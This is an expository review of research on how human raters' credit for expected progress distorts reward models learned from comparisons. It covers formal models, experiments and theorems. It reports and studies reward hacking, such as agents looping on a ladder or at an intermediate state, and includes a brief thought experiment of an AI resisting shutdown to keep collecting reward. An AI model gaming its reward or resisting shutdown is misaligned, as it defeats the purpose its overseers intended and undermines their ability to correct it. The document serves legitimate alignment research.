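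The robot's trainer knew the method well and deliberately reduced the praise for behaviour the robot had mastered. The trial shows that a program can make good use of such feedback, but not that ordinary people give it.

### Encouragement and guidance

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal let untrained people teach a simulated robot a new task by controlling its reward. People used the reward to comment on what the robot had done, but also to guide what it would do next. Thomaz (2006) calls the second kind *anticipatory rewards*. An ordinary reinforcement learning program can't distinguish the two kinds, so it credits both to whatever the robot has just done.

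These people also gave more positive than negative feedback. Thomaz suggests they may have wanted to motivate the robot or felt that it was ignoring their criticism. This encouragement could produce loops, because people who are reluctant to criticise will punish a step back too lightly. But in Experiment 1a, where people had to react to every possible move, nearly all of them created loops even though they used rewards and punishments about equally.

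Thomaz also found that people changed their strategy as they learned more about how the robot behaved, and MacGlashan and colleagues' participants were sensitive to how good their dog was. This makes it more striking that the teachers in Experiment 3 kept giving credit to learners that exploited it. People notice whether a learner is doing well, but they may not realize that their own praise is holding it back.

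Designers can make use of these habits. *Sophie's Kitchen*, an MIT Media Lab account of the experiments with the simulated robot, reports that an agent designed around the way people teach learned faster and more effectively.

### When people know that they are training an AI

The people in all these experiments knew they were teaching. Someone who compares stored clips has no learner in front of them but may know that a company will use their answers to train one. Research on a different kind of choice suggests that this knowledge can change what people do.

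In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the sums were $1 to $6 and each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants.

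In the 2024 study, the experimenters told some players that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. These players changed their answers to teach the AI to make fair offers, even if they would never face it themselves. They also kept to their new behaviour in a later session, although they knew their answers would no longer train anything. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) had already found that people would give up money to teach an AI to make fair offers.

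Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, asked whether people plan carefully what they teach an AI. Some players trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including their own in a later session. Accepting unfair offers would have earned these players money at once and taught the AI to accept such offers from them later, but they rejected the unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI.

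These results show that people may try to teach an AI through their answers when they know it will learn from them, and that they don't necessarily work out how it will use what it learns. They don't explain why people give credit for progress, because the ultimatum game has no intermediate steps. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites this work as a reason to treat raters' answers as survey responses, which depend on how and why someone asks, rather than as direct readings of what people want.

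### Messages or clumsy shaping?

Behaviour analysis explains part of this record well. A person shaping a behaviour should reward approximations, and nearly everyone did. They should also give less credit for steps the learner has mastered, as people did in Experiments 2a and 2b. MacGlashan and colleagues' participants in effect raised the criterion when they rewarded a detour by a bad dog and punished the same detour by a good one.

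Skinner's procedure does not explain why people kept rewarding a learner that went back and forth to collect the reward. In Experiment 3, a trainer who followed it would have stopped rewarding steps along the path and withheld the reward until the dog went through the door.

One possible reply is that amateurs are bad at shaping behavior. The busy mother in Skinner's example taught her child to shout without realizing it, and the designers of the bicycle that rode in circles made a similar mistake even though they understood reinforcement learning. The teachers in Experiment 3 saw at most 100 moves and had to work out for themselves how the learner worked. They may have been trying to provide good incentives without knowing how.

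The reply is also supported by the fact that real animals do not always maximise reward, as Galbicka's rats showed. A habit of praising every step might work well enough on such animals, and people could carry it over to a program on which it fails. Ho and colleagues' experiments show that people don't teach as if the learner were maximising its reward, which does not quite rule out that they are shaping.

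People's feedback taught the whole route to learners that interpreted it as a message, which we would not expect if people had been handing out incentives at random. But praising right steps and scolding wrong ones is also the simplest rule anyone could try, whatever they hoped to achieve, so the feedback's success as a message doesn't prove that people meant it as one.

Ho and colleagues do not fully separate the two strategies, and they expect people to mix them in many situations. They point out that praise and punishment would be odd signals if they were not also pleasant and unpleasant. If the signals were arbitrary, a teacher could just as well use a shock to mean "right" and a biscuit to mean "wrong".

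The evidence rules out one version of the behaviour-analysis explanation, in which people adjust their rewards to how the learner responds to them. People may still be trying to shape the learner's behaviour, but clumsily, or they may be using rewards to send messages. These experiments don't show which, because both would produce much the same feedback.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing what people believe about the learner while keeping its behaviour the same. Everyone would watch the same dog walk towards the house, turn back and walk forward again. The experimenters would tell one group that the dog takes feedback as a comment on what its owner wants, and another that it does whatever brings the most treats. They would tell a third group nothing.

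The third group should give the same feedback as those who think the dog understands comments if people normally send messages, or the same as those who think it wants treats if people normally try to provide incentives. This comparison would be informative only if the first two groups differed, so it would help to test skill separately. The experimenters could show everyone two fixed rules for giving feedback and ask which would get a dog that wants treats into the house. If someone chose the right rule but had not used it, a lack of skill would not explain their feedback. Professional animal trainers should also take part, because they would presumably withdraw the credit for intermediate steps if lack of skill were the only problem.

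A second experiment could use stored clips, which are closer to the comparisons engineers use to fit reward models. Experimenters would tell half the raters that their answers will train a robot, and the other half that their answers won't. If both groups favoured the robot that gets closer to its goal, the wish to teach could not be the main reason for that preference. Showing some raters the robot's earlier attempts would reveal how much improvement matters to them.

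Some of the clips should also involve luck, because good luck improves a robot's prospects without making its decision right. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes a car that can drive into a tunnel and come out of another one chosen at random. A sheep blocks one exit, and a car that hits it loses 50 points and ends its run. In one clip the car takes this risk and comes out in a good position. In the other it makes the best decisions but ends up further from the goal. A rater who wants to mark correct actions should choose the second clip, and a rater who judges by prospects should choose the first.

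## How do comparisons turn expected success into reward?

A rater who judges by prospects and one who judges by the quality of decisions can disagree even when luck plays no part. For example, suppose the robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its marked square. In clip A, it starts eight steps from the square and walks two steps towards it. In clip B, it starts three steps away, takes one step back and then returns to where it was. The first rater would prefer clip B, because the robot has three steps left instead of six. The second would prefer clip A, because the robot in clip B wasted two steps.

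### Three ways to score a clip

Partial return, bootstrapped return and regret can each serve as a clip's score in the logistic formula. Write $s_0$ for the state in which a clip starts, $s_T$ for the state in which it ends, and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The three scores are then

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T)$$

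$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big]$$

$V$ is the value the rater assigns to a state, which may be wrong, and $V^*$ is the state's value if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Regret is the return the agent has lost, which equals the best return available at the start minus the sum of the return earned during the clip and the best return still available at the end. Less regret is better, so it enters the logistic formula with a minus sign.

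This version of regret works when each action has only one possible result. If chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues add up the gap at each step between the expected return of the best action and that of the action taken. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins still has regret by this measure because buying the ticket was a bad bet, whereas partial return counts the winnings.

For the robot, $V^*$ is minus the number of steps left. If the rater expects the robot to walk straight to the square after each clip, $V$ equals $V^*$.

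| Score | Clip A (from 8 steps away to 6) | Clip B (3 steps away, back to 4, then 3 again) | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | Either, 50% each |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 − 6 = −8 | −2 − 3 = −5 | B, 95% |
| Regret | −8 − (−8) = 0 | −3 − (−5) = 2 | A, 88% |

The prediction from bootstrapped return depends on the rater's forecast. Assmus and colleagues assume that raters forecast, with some error, how the agent they are watching will continue, because people may not know what the best policy is. Someone who has just seen the robot in clip B dither might expect it to waste another ten steps. That forecast would lower clip B's score from −5 to −15, and the rater would clearly prefer clip A.

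Some pairs of clips can't distinguish between the models. If both clips start in the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels, so regret predicts the same choice as bootstrapped return with correct values. If both end in the same state, $V(s_T)$ cancels, so bootstrapped return predicts the same choice as partial return. To find out which model describes people best, experimenters need pairs with different start states and different end states.

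### Judging a delivery van

Knox and colleagues collected such pairs in a game where a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the run. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin on a square adds a point and a roadblock takes one away. The experimenters described the points as dollars, told people the aim was to make as much money as possible, and let them drive the van first. Because they had chosen the reward function, the experimenters could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip.

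The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They dropped 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 made 1,812 choices between clips of three moves each. The results therefore describe attentive people who had learned the reward function, unlike most raters.

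Knox and colleagues scored each model by averaging the logarithmic penalty from the fitting procedure over people's answers. The last column of the table shows this average converted back into a typical probability.

| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

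Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. This is partly because the experimenters deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, and partly because no model can assign a "same" answer a probability above 50 per cent.

The last row is more informative about what people were doing, because its formula has a free weight for each ingredient. The best fit, scaled so that the largest weight is 1, was −0.53 for the value of the starting state, 1 for the partial return and 0.94 for the value of the final state. In the same order, the weights would be 0, 1 and 0 for partial return, 0, 1 and 1 for bootstrapped return, and −1, 1 and 1 for regret. People gave the van's prospects at the end of a clip almost as much weight as the money it had made during the clip. They gave its starting position about half the weight that regret requires,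 which puts them about midway between regret and bootstrapped return. With these weights the two robot clips get almost equal scores, because the good decisions in clip A nearly make up for the greater distance.

Nothing in the van's world depended on chance, so the experiment can't show whether people would forgive a good decision that turned out badly.

### Better reward functions from the same choices

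Knox and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the choices, once assuming partial return and once assuming regret, and worked out the best policy for each. They scored these policies by the true reward, with 0 meaning no better than random driving and 1 meaning perfect. When they split the choices into groups of about 180 or more, both assumptions always produced a policy that scored above 0.9, and the regret policy nearly always scored slightly higher. With groups of about 18 to 90 choices, assuming regret produced a policy above 0.9 more often. They also tried bootstrapped return with correct values, since it seemed plausible that people would ignore where a clip started, but it never did better than regret.

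On the first batch of 1,437 choices, the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7, much worse than random driving, while the one learned with regret scored 0.999. This gap came from how the clips were paired, not from people giving credit for progress. Both clips in each pair contained the same number of moves before any ending, so the choices could not determine what constant to add to every reward, and the wrong constant can make a van avoid its destination. Knox and colleagues fixed this by adding clips that ended early and assuming zero reward after the end. When they removed those clips, the partial-return score fell back to −12.7.

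The experiment also limited the harm that credit for progress could do. The learned reward functions had only six parameters, as many as the game has sources of reward, so they apparently could not represent the idea that being near the destination is good. A neural network that sees the whole screen has ample capacity to represent it.

### When the credit helps

Rewarding partial progress can help an agent that would otherwise go a long time without reward. Christiano and colleagues saw human raters do this in the racing game Enduro, where they rewarded any progress towards passing a car. An agent that tries actions at random seldom passes one, so the score gives it little reward to learn from. Simulated raters who compared clips by their score didn't help much either. The agent trained on human choices beat one trained on the true score with A3C, a standard learning algorithm. It did about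 as well as DQN, another algorithm trained on the score, so the human credit only made up for a weakness of A3C.

For Ant, a simulated walking robot, human raters were instructed to prefer a robot that was upright, or failing that the one with the higher body, and to use its speed to the right only as a tiebreaker. The agent trained on their comparisons did clearly better than one trained by simulated raters that compared clips by the true reward. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the human raters' version of that bonus was more useful.

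Each of these human results comes from a single training run, whereas the curves for the other methods average three or five runs. The Ant result also shows the benefit of a good instruction, since the experimenters had asked raters to give credit for partial progress. Raters gave it on their own only in Enduro. Still, both results fit the theory of shaping rewards, which predicts that a learner finds the goal sooner if it gets some reward along the way.

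Christiano and colleagues noticed the same benefit with simulated raters, whose 1,400 choices produced slightly better agents on the simulated robots than the true reward did. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because fitting gives positive reward to behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. The simulated raters counted only the reward inside each clip, so if the suggestion is right, expected success can get into a reward model through the fitting alone, much as the lamp got credit for the robot's arrival. Marklund and Van Roy cite the robot experiments as a sign that human choices depend on anticipated reward. Enduro is better evidence for that than this finding, which can't support it because the simulated raters anticipated nothing.

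### How a value becomes a reward

Marklund and colleagues proved that in one simple setting, the standard method learns only the rater's forecasts. The rater compares single steps that begin in the same state and chooses by bootstrapped return. The engineer assumes the rater chooses by partial return and fits a reward to each state. Given unlimited choices and enough different pairs to link all the states, each state's learned reward equals the value the rater assigns to it, plus a constant.

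The proof is short. Suppose one step leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and the other from $s_0$ to $s_1'$. The rater compares $r(s_0) + V(s_1)$ with $r(s_0) + V(s_1')$. The true reward $r(s_0)$ is the same on both sides and cancels, so the choice depends only on the two values. The reward model compares $\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1)$ with $\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1')$, and $\hat r(s_0)$ cancels too. (The proof counts the reward of the state in which a clip ends, although the formula for the fitted model printed in the paper leaves it out.) For the model to predict the rater's choices exactly, we need

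$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V(s_1)-V(s_1'))}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1'))}}$$

which is true only if $\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1') = V(s_1) - V(s_1')$. The learned rewards of any two states that raters compare in this way must differ by exactly as much as their values do. If a chain of comparisons links two states, adding up the differences along the chain gives the same result for them.

We can check this in the first corridor, where only square 4 has a reward and a rater expects the agent to keep stepping right. The values of the four squares are 7.29, 8.10, 9 and 10.

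| Both clips start in | They end in | Difference in value | Chance that the rater prefers the step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | Square 2, or square 1 again (the wall blocks a step left) | 0.81 | 69% |
| Square 2 | Square 3 or square 1 | 1.71 | 85% |
| Square 3 | Square 4 or square 2 | 1.90 | 87% |

If the learned reward of square 1 is 0, the first row makes square 2 worth 0.81, the second makes square 3 worth 1.71, and the third makes square 4 worth 0.81 + 1.90 = 2.71. Adding 7.29 to each gives 7.29, 8.10, 9 and 10, which are the values of the four squares. The true rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so square 4 is ten points above square 3 in the true reward function but only one point above it in the learned one. An agent may therefore find that staying near the goal gives almost as much reward as reaching it.

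Without the first row of the table, the comparisons would link square 1 only to square 3 and square 2 only to square 4, and we couldn't tell from the choices how the two pairs relate.

An engineer would have trouble spotting the mistake because the learned rewards predict every choice perfectly and would pass any test on new choices of the same kind. The true rewards would fail such a test because they predict a tie between the two steps from square 2. Collecting more choices only brings the learned rewards closer to the values. The learned rewards also reflect the rater's forecasts, even when those are wrong. A rater who expects the agent to toss a coin at every step would produce learned rewards that match the values for coin tosses, and one who wrongly believes there is a door would produce rewards that lead the agent to the wall.

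The theorem also covers raters who judge by regret, as long as they have the values right and each action has only one possible result. This is because all its pairs start in the same state, where regret and bootstrapped return lead to the same choices. If clips start in different states and the reward model can score actions as well as states, a rater who judges by regret teaches the model the advantage of each action rather than the value of each state. Marklund and Van Roy show that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the rater is right about how the environment works. It therefore matters a good deal that people's judgments of the van fell between the two models.

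### What changes with longer clips

Real clips last longer than one step, and Marklund and colleagues say that the standard method then learns some mixture of reward and value. The rater counts the reward from every step but adds the forecast only once, at the end. Suppose one robot earns a point more per step than another but finishes in a place worth five points less. After two steps, a rater who uses bootstrapped return puts the second robot ahead by three points. After five steps they are level, and after twenty the first robot leads by fifteen.

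This only helps if the clips contain some reward. In chess, if only winning is rewarded, the forecast decides every comparison between clips that end before the game does, even clips of forty moves.

With longer clips, there may also be no set of learned rewards that fits all the choices, as with the walk from square 1 to square 3 and its reverse. The best fit is then a compromise that depends on which pairs the raters happened to see. Marklund and Van Roy give a small example in which one action has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of 0.5. In one pair of clips, the first action happens to lead to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth −1. Adding reward and state value gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so the rater prefers the action with no reward 82 per cent of the time. If this pair comes up often enough, the reward model will rank the two actions the wrong way round. This can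 happen even if the rater's values for the states are correct.

The forecast keeps most of its weight in clips of the usual length. Assmus and colleagues multiply it by the discount factor once for every step before the last. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps 79 per cent of its weight in a clip of 25 steps, the length that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games, and 37 per cent in a clip of 100.

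Engineers have other reasons to keep clips short. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a shorter one, but less per frame. Very short clips also wasted time, because raters needed a while just to understand the situation. The researchers chose the shortest length at which rating time grew in proportion to clip length. Assmus and colleagues, whose method skips the reward model and trains the agent directly on comparisons, also got worse agents when clips were too short or too long.

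### When the rater's standard rises

Giving credit for expected success would distort the labels even if raters' standards never changed. A rater who, like an animal trainer, expects more as the agent improves adds a second distortion. They may be delighted on the first day by a robot that shuffles forward without falling over, then disappointed by the same shuffle a month later. A reward model that assigns one fixed number to each state and action can't match both labels.

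If raters gave marks out of ten, the shuffle might get an 8 at first and a 4 later, and the model would have to settle for something in between. Comparisons avoid much of this. Suppose the rater scores two clips as $R_A$ and $R_B$ and takes off an amount $c$ that grows as the standard rises. The difference is

$$(R_A - c) - (R_B - c) = R_A - R_B$$

so the standard drops out, however high it has become. This may be one reason why Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, although they did not test that explanation.

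The shuffle wins its early comparisons and loses its later ones, when the other clip shows a robot that can run. This isn't a problem, because the shuffle ends up with a middling reward, just as a chess player who beats beginners and loses to masters ends up with a middling rating. Similarly, in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the three dogs, whether people praised the detour depended on the dog, but presumably all the evaluators would have ranked the direct route above the detour and the detour above a walk across the forbidden tiles. Comparisons would have recorded that ranking but not the disagreement about praise.

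Comparisons don't help if the rising standard changes which differences the rater cares about. Early in training, a rater may prefer a dog that faces the cupboard to one that looks away. Later, the same rater may want to see the handle touched and call both dogs failures, which makes the pair a tie. Suppose half the labels for a pair come from the early period, when the rater chose the better clip 85 per cent of the time, and half are later ties. The model is then fitted to a probability of about 67 per cent, which shrinks the learned reward gap between the clips from 1.71 to 0.72. It still gives some credit for facing the cupboard, though a trainer would by now give none.

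Two details of Christiano and colleagues' procedure limit this drift in raters' standards. They told the people judging Atari clips not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives left or had reached a more advanced level, which discourages raters from marking a clip down because the agent ought to be doing better by now. The reward model for Atari also learned only from the latest 3,000 labels, so judgements made under an old standard eventually dropped out. The researchers did this because the agent's behaviour changes during training. They didn't measure whether the raters' standards change too, so the size of this distortion in practice is unclear.

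Credit for expected success remains after the comparison because it differs between the two clips. If a rater subtracts $c$ from both scores and adds the value of each clip's final state, $c$ cancels, but the difference between the two values stays in the label unless both clips end in the same state. A trainer stops feeding a dog for walking up to the cupboard once it does so every time. But a rater who compares that dog with one on the far side of the room will keep choosing the dog at the cupboard, and each choice trains the reward model to assign reward to standing there.

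## How far can the learned objective depart from the intended one?

A reward for standing at the cupboard does little harm if the dog can earn more by touching the handle, but it does a lot if the dog can stand there all day and has to wait a long time between touches of the handle. Marklund and colleagues constructed a three-state task that is a simple model of this second situation.

### A task with three states

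The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step it can stay there or try to reach an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. From the instrumental state, the agent can stay put or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M. After one step at the goal, it returns to the common state. The task never ends, and a policy's score is its undiscounted long-run average reward per step.

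Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always tries to move on spends 100 steps on average in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. A round therefore averages 102 steps and earns 19 points, and no other policy does better. Now suppose the learned reward function matches the intended one in the common state and at the goal, but gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1.

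| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 19/102, or 0.19 | 21/102, or 0.21 |
| Never leave the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the instrumental state and stay there | −1 | 1 |

An agent trained on the learned rewards goes to the instrumental state and stays there. Doing nothing would have served the person better. The learned function still gives the goal 20 times as much reward as the instrumental state, but the agent can reach the goal at most about once every 102 steps under any policy, so the goal's 20 points average only about 0.2 per step.

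If $\hat r_1$, $\hat r_2$ and $\hat r_3$ are the learned rewards of the common state, the instrumental state and the goal, and $\hat r_2$ is higher than $\hat r_1$, the agent stays in the instrumental state when

$$\hat r_2 > \frac{\hat r_1 + \varepsilon \hat r_3}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The right-hand side is the average learned reward per step over the rest of the round. Here it is 0.198, so even a learned reward of 0.2 for the instrumental state would trap the agent.

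If ε is 1/15, a round takes 17 steps and the threshold rises to 20/16, or 1.25. A learned reward of 1 is now too low to trap the agent, because moving on earns 21/17, or about 1.24, per step. The agent therefore does what the person wanted. The error in the reward function is the same as before, but it does no harm because the agent can return to the goal six times as often.

### How little credit is enough

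Marklund and colleagues define *conflation* as mixing the value of states into their reward. A learned reward function $\hat r$ conflates the two if

$$c\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

for some positive number $c$, some number $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. Here $r$ is the true reward and $V^*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, counting only reward above or below the long-run average. The numbers $c$ and $k$ allow for a different scale and zero point, which don't affect the best policy in a task that never ends. The degree of conflation, $\beta$, is the share of value in the mixture.

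When ε is 1/100, the instrumental state has a value 18.6 points above the common state, and the goal has a value 19.8 points above it. Value therefore hardly distinguishes the instrumental state from the goal. If value makes up 10 per cent of the mixture, the learned reward of the instrumental state rises from −1 to about 1, and any share above about 6 per cent is enough to trap the agent. When ε is 1/15, that threshold is about 13 per cent.

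Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this calculation. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the learned rewards earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof works when ε is less than a third of that degree and M is more than nine divided by the square of that degree. For a degree of 10 per cent, this means an ε below 1/30 and an M above 900. The trap can also occur with a much smaller M, such as 20.

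Theorem 3 concerns reward functions learned from comparisons of single steps, which equal the value of each state plus a constant. In this case $\beta$ is 1, and the agent stays in the instrumental state whenever M exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. With ε at 1/15, any M above 1.08 is enough. If M is below 1, reaching the goal doesn't make up for the reward lost by passing through the instrumental state, so the agent gets stuck there for almost every goal worth reaching. The rater in this theorem knows the value of every state exactly, so a better-informed rater wouldn't help. The wrong constant isn't the cause either. It sent Knox and colleagues' delivery van away from its destination, but this task has no ending for the agent to avoid.

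Both theorems cover only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work and say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward models. They expect the same trouble in other environments that have two properties:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

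Marklund and colleagues illustrate these properties with two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for longer and longer periods. If its reward model rewards each short period of resistance, and patients leave once they are cured, the therapist could collect more reward by repeating the short exercises forever than by curing them. Its provider would presumably notice and correct this, but Marklund and colleagues expect that another intermediate goal might then take its place.

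The other case is a thought experiment about an AI system that people want to shut down. Steps towards shutdown earn credit because they lead to what people want, so the system may stay on to keep earning credit for them. This differs from the usual argument that AI systems might resist shutdown because they have to keep running to achieve their other goals.

### The ladder and the window

An early test with video games produced behaviour much like the three-state trap. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated recordings of a skilled player, then learned from a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program compared the clips by the points scored in each.

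The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents earned more reward from the model as their actual game scores collapsed, and they did much worse than agents that had learned alongside the reward model.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe how the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues had joined successive games into one continuous run, so the agent could have gone for the key again in a new game, but staying on the ladder earned it learned reward at every step. Joining the games makes the task even more like the three-state example than it is in Marklund and colleagues' account, where completing the level ends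 the game and the agent can't revisit the goal.

The reward model in this failure almost certainly learned from the program that counted points, because Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and ran each setup with human raters only once. A human rater's forecasts therefore probably did not cause the failure. They blame poor timing in the reward. Their reward models matched the score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. If the model rewards the key a little early, it rewards the agent for being on the ladder. The case still shows what an agent may do when an intermediate state earns reward, whatever the reason.

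In Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes it jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues infer that the reward model gave credit for almost catching the suspect, and they treat this as a different error from rewarding partial progress. A near miss looks like a catch but brings the agent no closer to one. In this respect it resembles the lamp that lit up when the robot arrived. Climbing the ladder does bring the agent closer to the key, so it is more like square 3 of the corridor.

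The runs with human raters give more evidence about credit for progress. The raters were contractors who were told to judge only the outcomes visible in the clips. Agents trained on their choices played better than agents trained on the point-counting program's choices in one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues attribute both the improvement and much of the harm to the raters' attempts to shape the agent's behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, raters punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Labelling mistakes also contributed to the poor result in that game.

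In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. It sacrificed its score for hits, which normally help it score, just as the chess program throws away a winning position to capture a queen.

The human raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour. They found that agents persistently exploited a reward model only after feedback collection had stopped, and concluded that people should keep judging the agent as it learns. But the pits formed in runs where people were still adding labels about every six hours. New judgements are unlikely to correct a reward model if raters keep favouring the same behaviour.

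### Starting again with a new agent

Good behavior doesn't prove that an agent's reward function is right, just as Agnes's jumps did not show what she had learned. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by training new agents on finished reward models. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. At each of several training budgets, they trained ten reward models, then five new agents on each model.

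When the original agent practised more between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but new agents trained with the same reward model ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the more practised agent produced too few clips of bad running, so the reward model learned to score good runners and gave poor guidance to beginners, which move quite differently.

The cause was clearer in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent rarely went outside, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes mistakenly gave very high rewards there. Some new agents pursued these false rewards and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the false rewards shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original one.

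A more recent test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* got better results with a different method. The method starts with a human-written reward function and uses comparisons to correct the steps it overrates. The repaired functions reliably trained new agents. Longer training on them maintained or improved performance in simulations of road traffic and pandemic lockdowns, but performance eventually got worse in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes. The other learning methods tested were often unstable, because a small change in a reward function can cause a large change in what an agent does.

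The labels in the HalfCheetah, two-room and repair experiments all came from simulated raters that counted true reward, so credit for progress can't explain the failures. Together with the Atari results, these experiments show that an agent can behave well while its reward function is badly wrong. None of these studies trained a new agent on a reward model known to contain human credit for progress, so we don't know how often such credit would cause the same kind of failure.

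### When the credit belongs to actions

Credit for approaching a goal does less harm if it goes to the right actions rather than to the states they lead to. When raters judge by regret, the reward model learns to give this kind of credit, because it learns each action's advantage, measured here against the best available action. In the three-state task with ε at 1/100, moving on from the instrumental state has an advantage of 0 and staying there has an advantage of about −1.19, so an agent trained on these advantages moves on.

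Knox and colleagues proved that using exact advantages as rewards always leaves the best policies unchanged. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the highest possible return is 0 and only the best actions achieve it, whatever the discount factor.

A learned advantage is only an approximation, however, and a constant error can't be detected by comparing equally long clips. For the robot that loses a point for every step until it reaches its square, a step towards the square has an advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2. If every learned score is 1.1 too high, stepping forward and back earns 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, and without discounting the robot can earn more by repeating this forever than by finishing. Scores that are too low can make an agent end a run as soon as possible, even when it should carry on.

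Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in 90 small grid tasks. In each task they varied the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and whether the raters made mistakes, which gave 1,080 runs. They compared an agent that used the learned advantages as reward with one that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which agent would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total reward.

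Adding clips that end early, which had fixed the delivery van's problem, also helped here by moving the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0. Without these clips, agents that used the advantages as reward performed poorly.

Learned advantages can also speed up learning. In 100 larger grid tasks, a standard learning program needed less practice with them than with the true reward, because the advantages immediately indicated whether an action was good. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward is "not ruinous" on average, though it often gives an agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task. Marklund and colleagues summarise these results more harshly, saying the agents did poorly.

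These results depend on raters judging purely by regret, but people's judgments of the delivery van fell between regret and bootstrapped return. A reward model fitted to their choices may therefore learn something between values and advantages, and neither the proof about advantages nor the three-state theorems show what an agent would do with it.

### When progress credit guides an agent well

Credit for progress often does little harm because it leads the agent along the route a person would take. Marklund and colleagues consider this objection, and a small change to the corridor shows when it fails.

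Suppose the agent can stand still, and square 4 no longer ends the run but gives 10 points for every step spent there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of the four squares are 72.9, 81, 90 and 100. An agent that receives these values as rewards walks to square 4 and stays there, as intended. Many simulated robot tasks are like this, because the robot can keep doing what people want, such as running or staying upright. This may be one reason the Ant robot in Christiano and colleagues' experiments did better when raters gave it credit for staying upright.

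Now suppose square 4 gives 10 points once and then sends the agent back to square 1. The values become 21.2, 23.6, 26.2 and 29.1. If the agent receives these values as rewards, circling through the squares earns an average of 25 per step, while standing on square 3 earns 26.2. The agent therefore stays on square 3, one step short of the goal, and earns no further true reward.

An agent that discounts distant rewards heavily is less likely to fall into such a trap. In the three-state task with ε at 1/100 and a learned reward of 1 for the instrumental state, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a total discounted reward of 10 by staying there forever and about 20 by always moving on. With the same reward function and a discount factor of 0.99, staying yields 100 and moving on yields about 41, so the agent stays.

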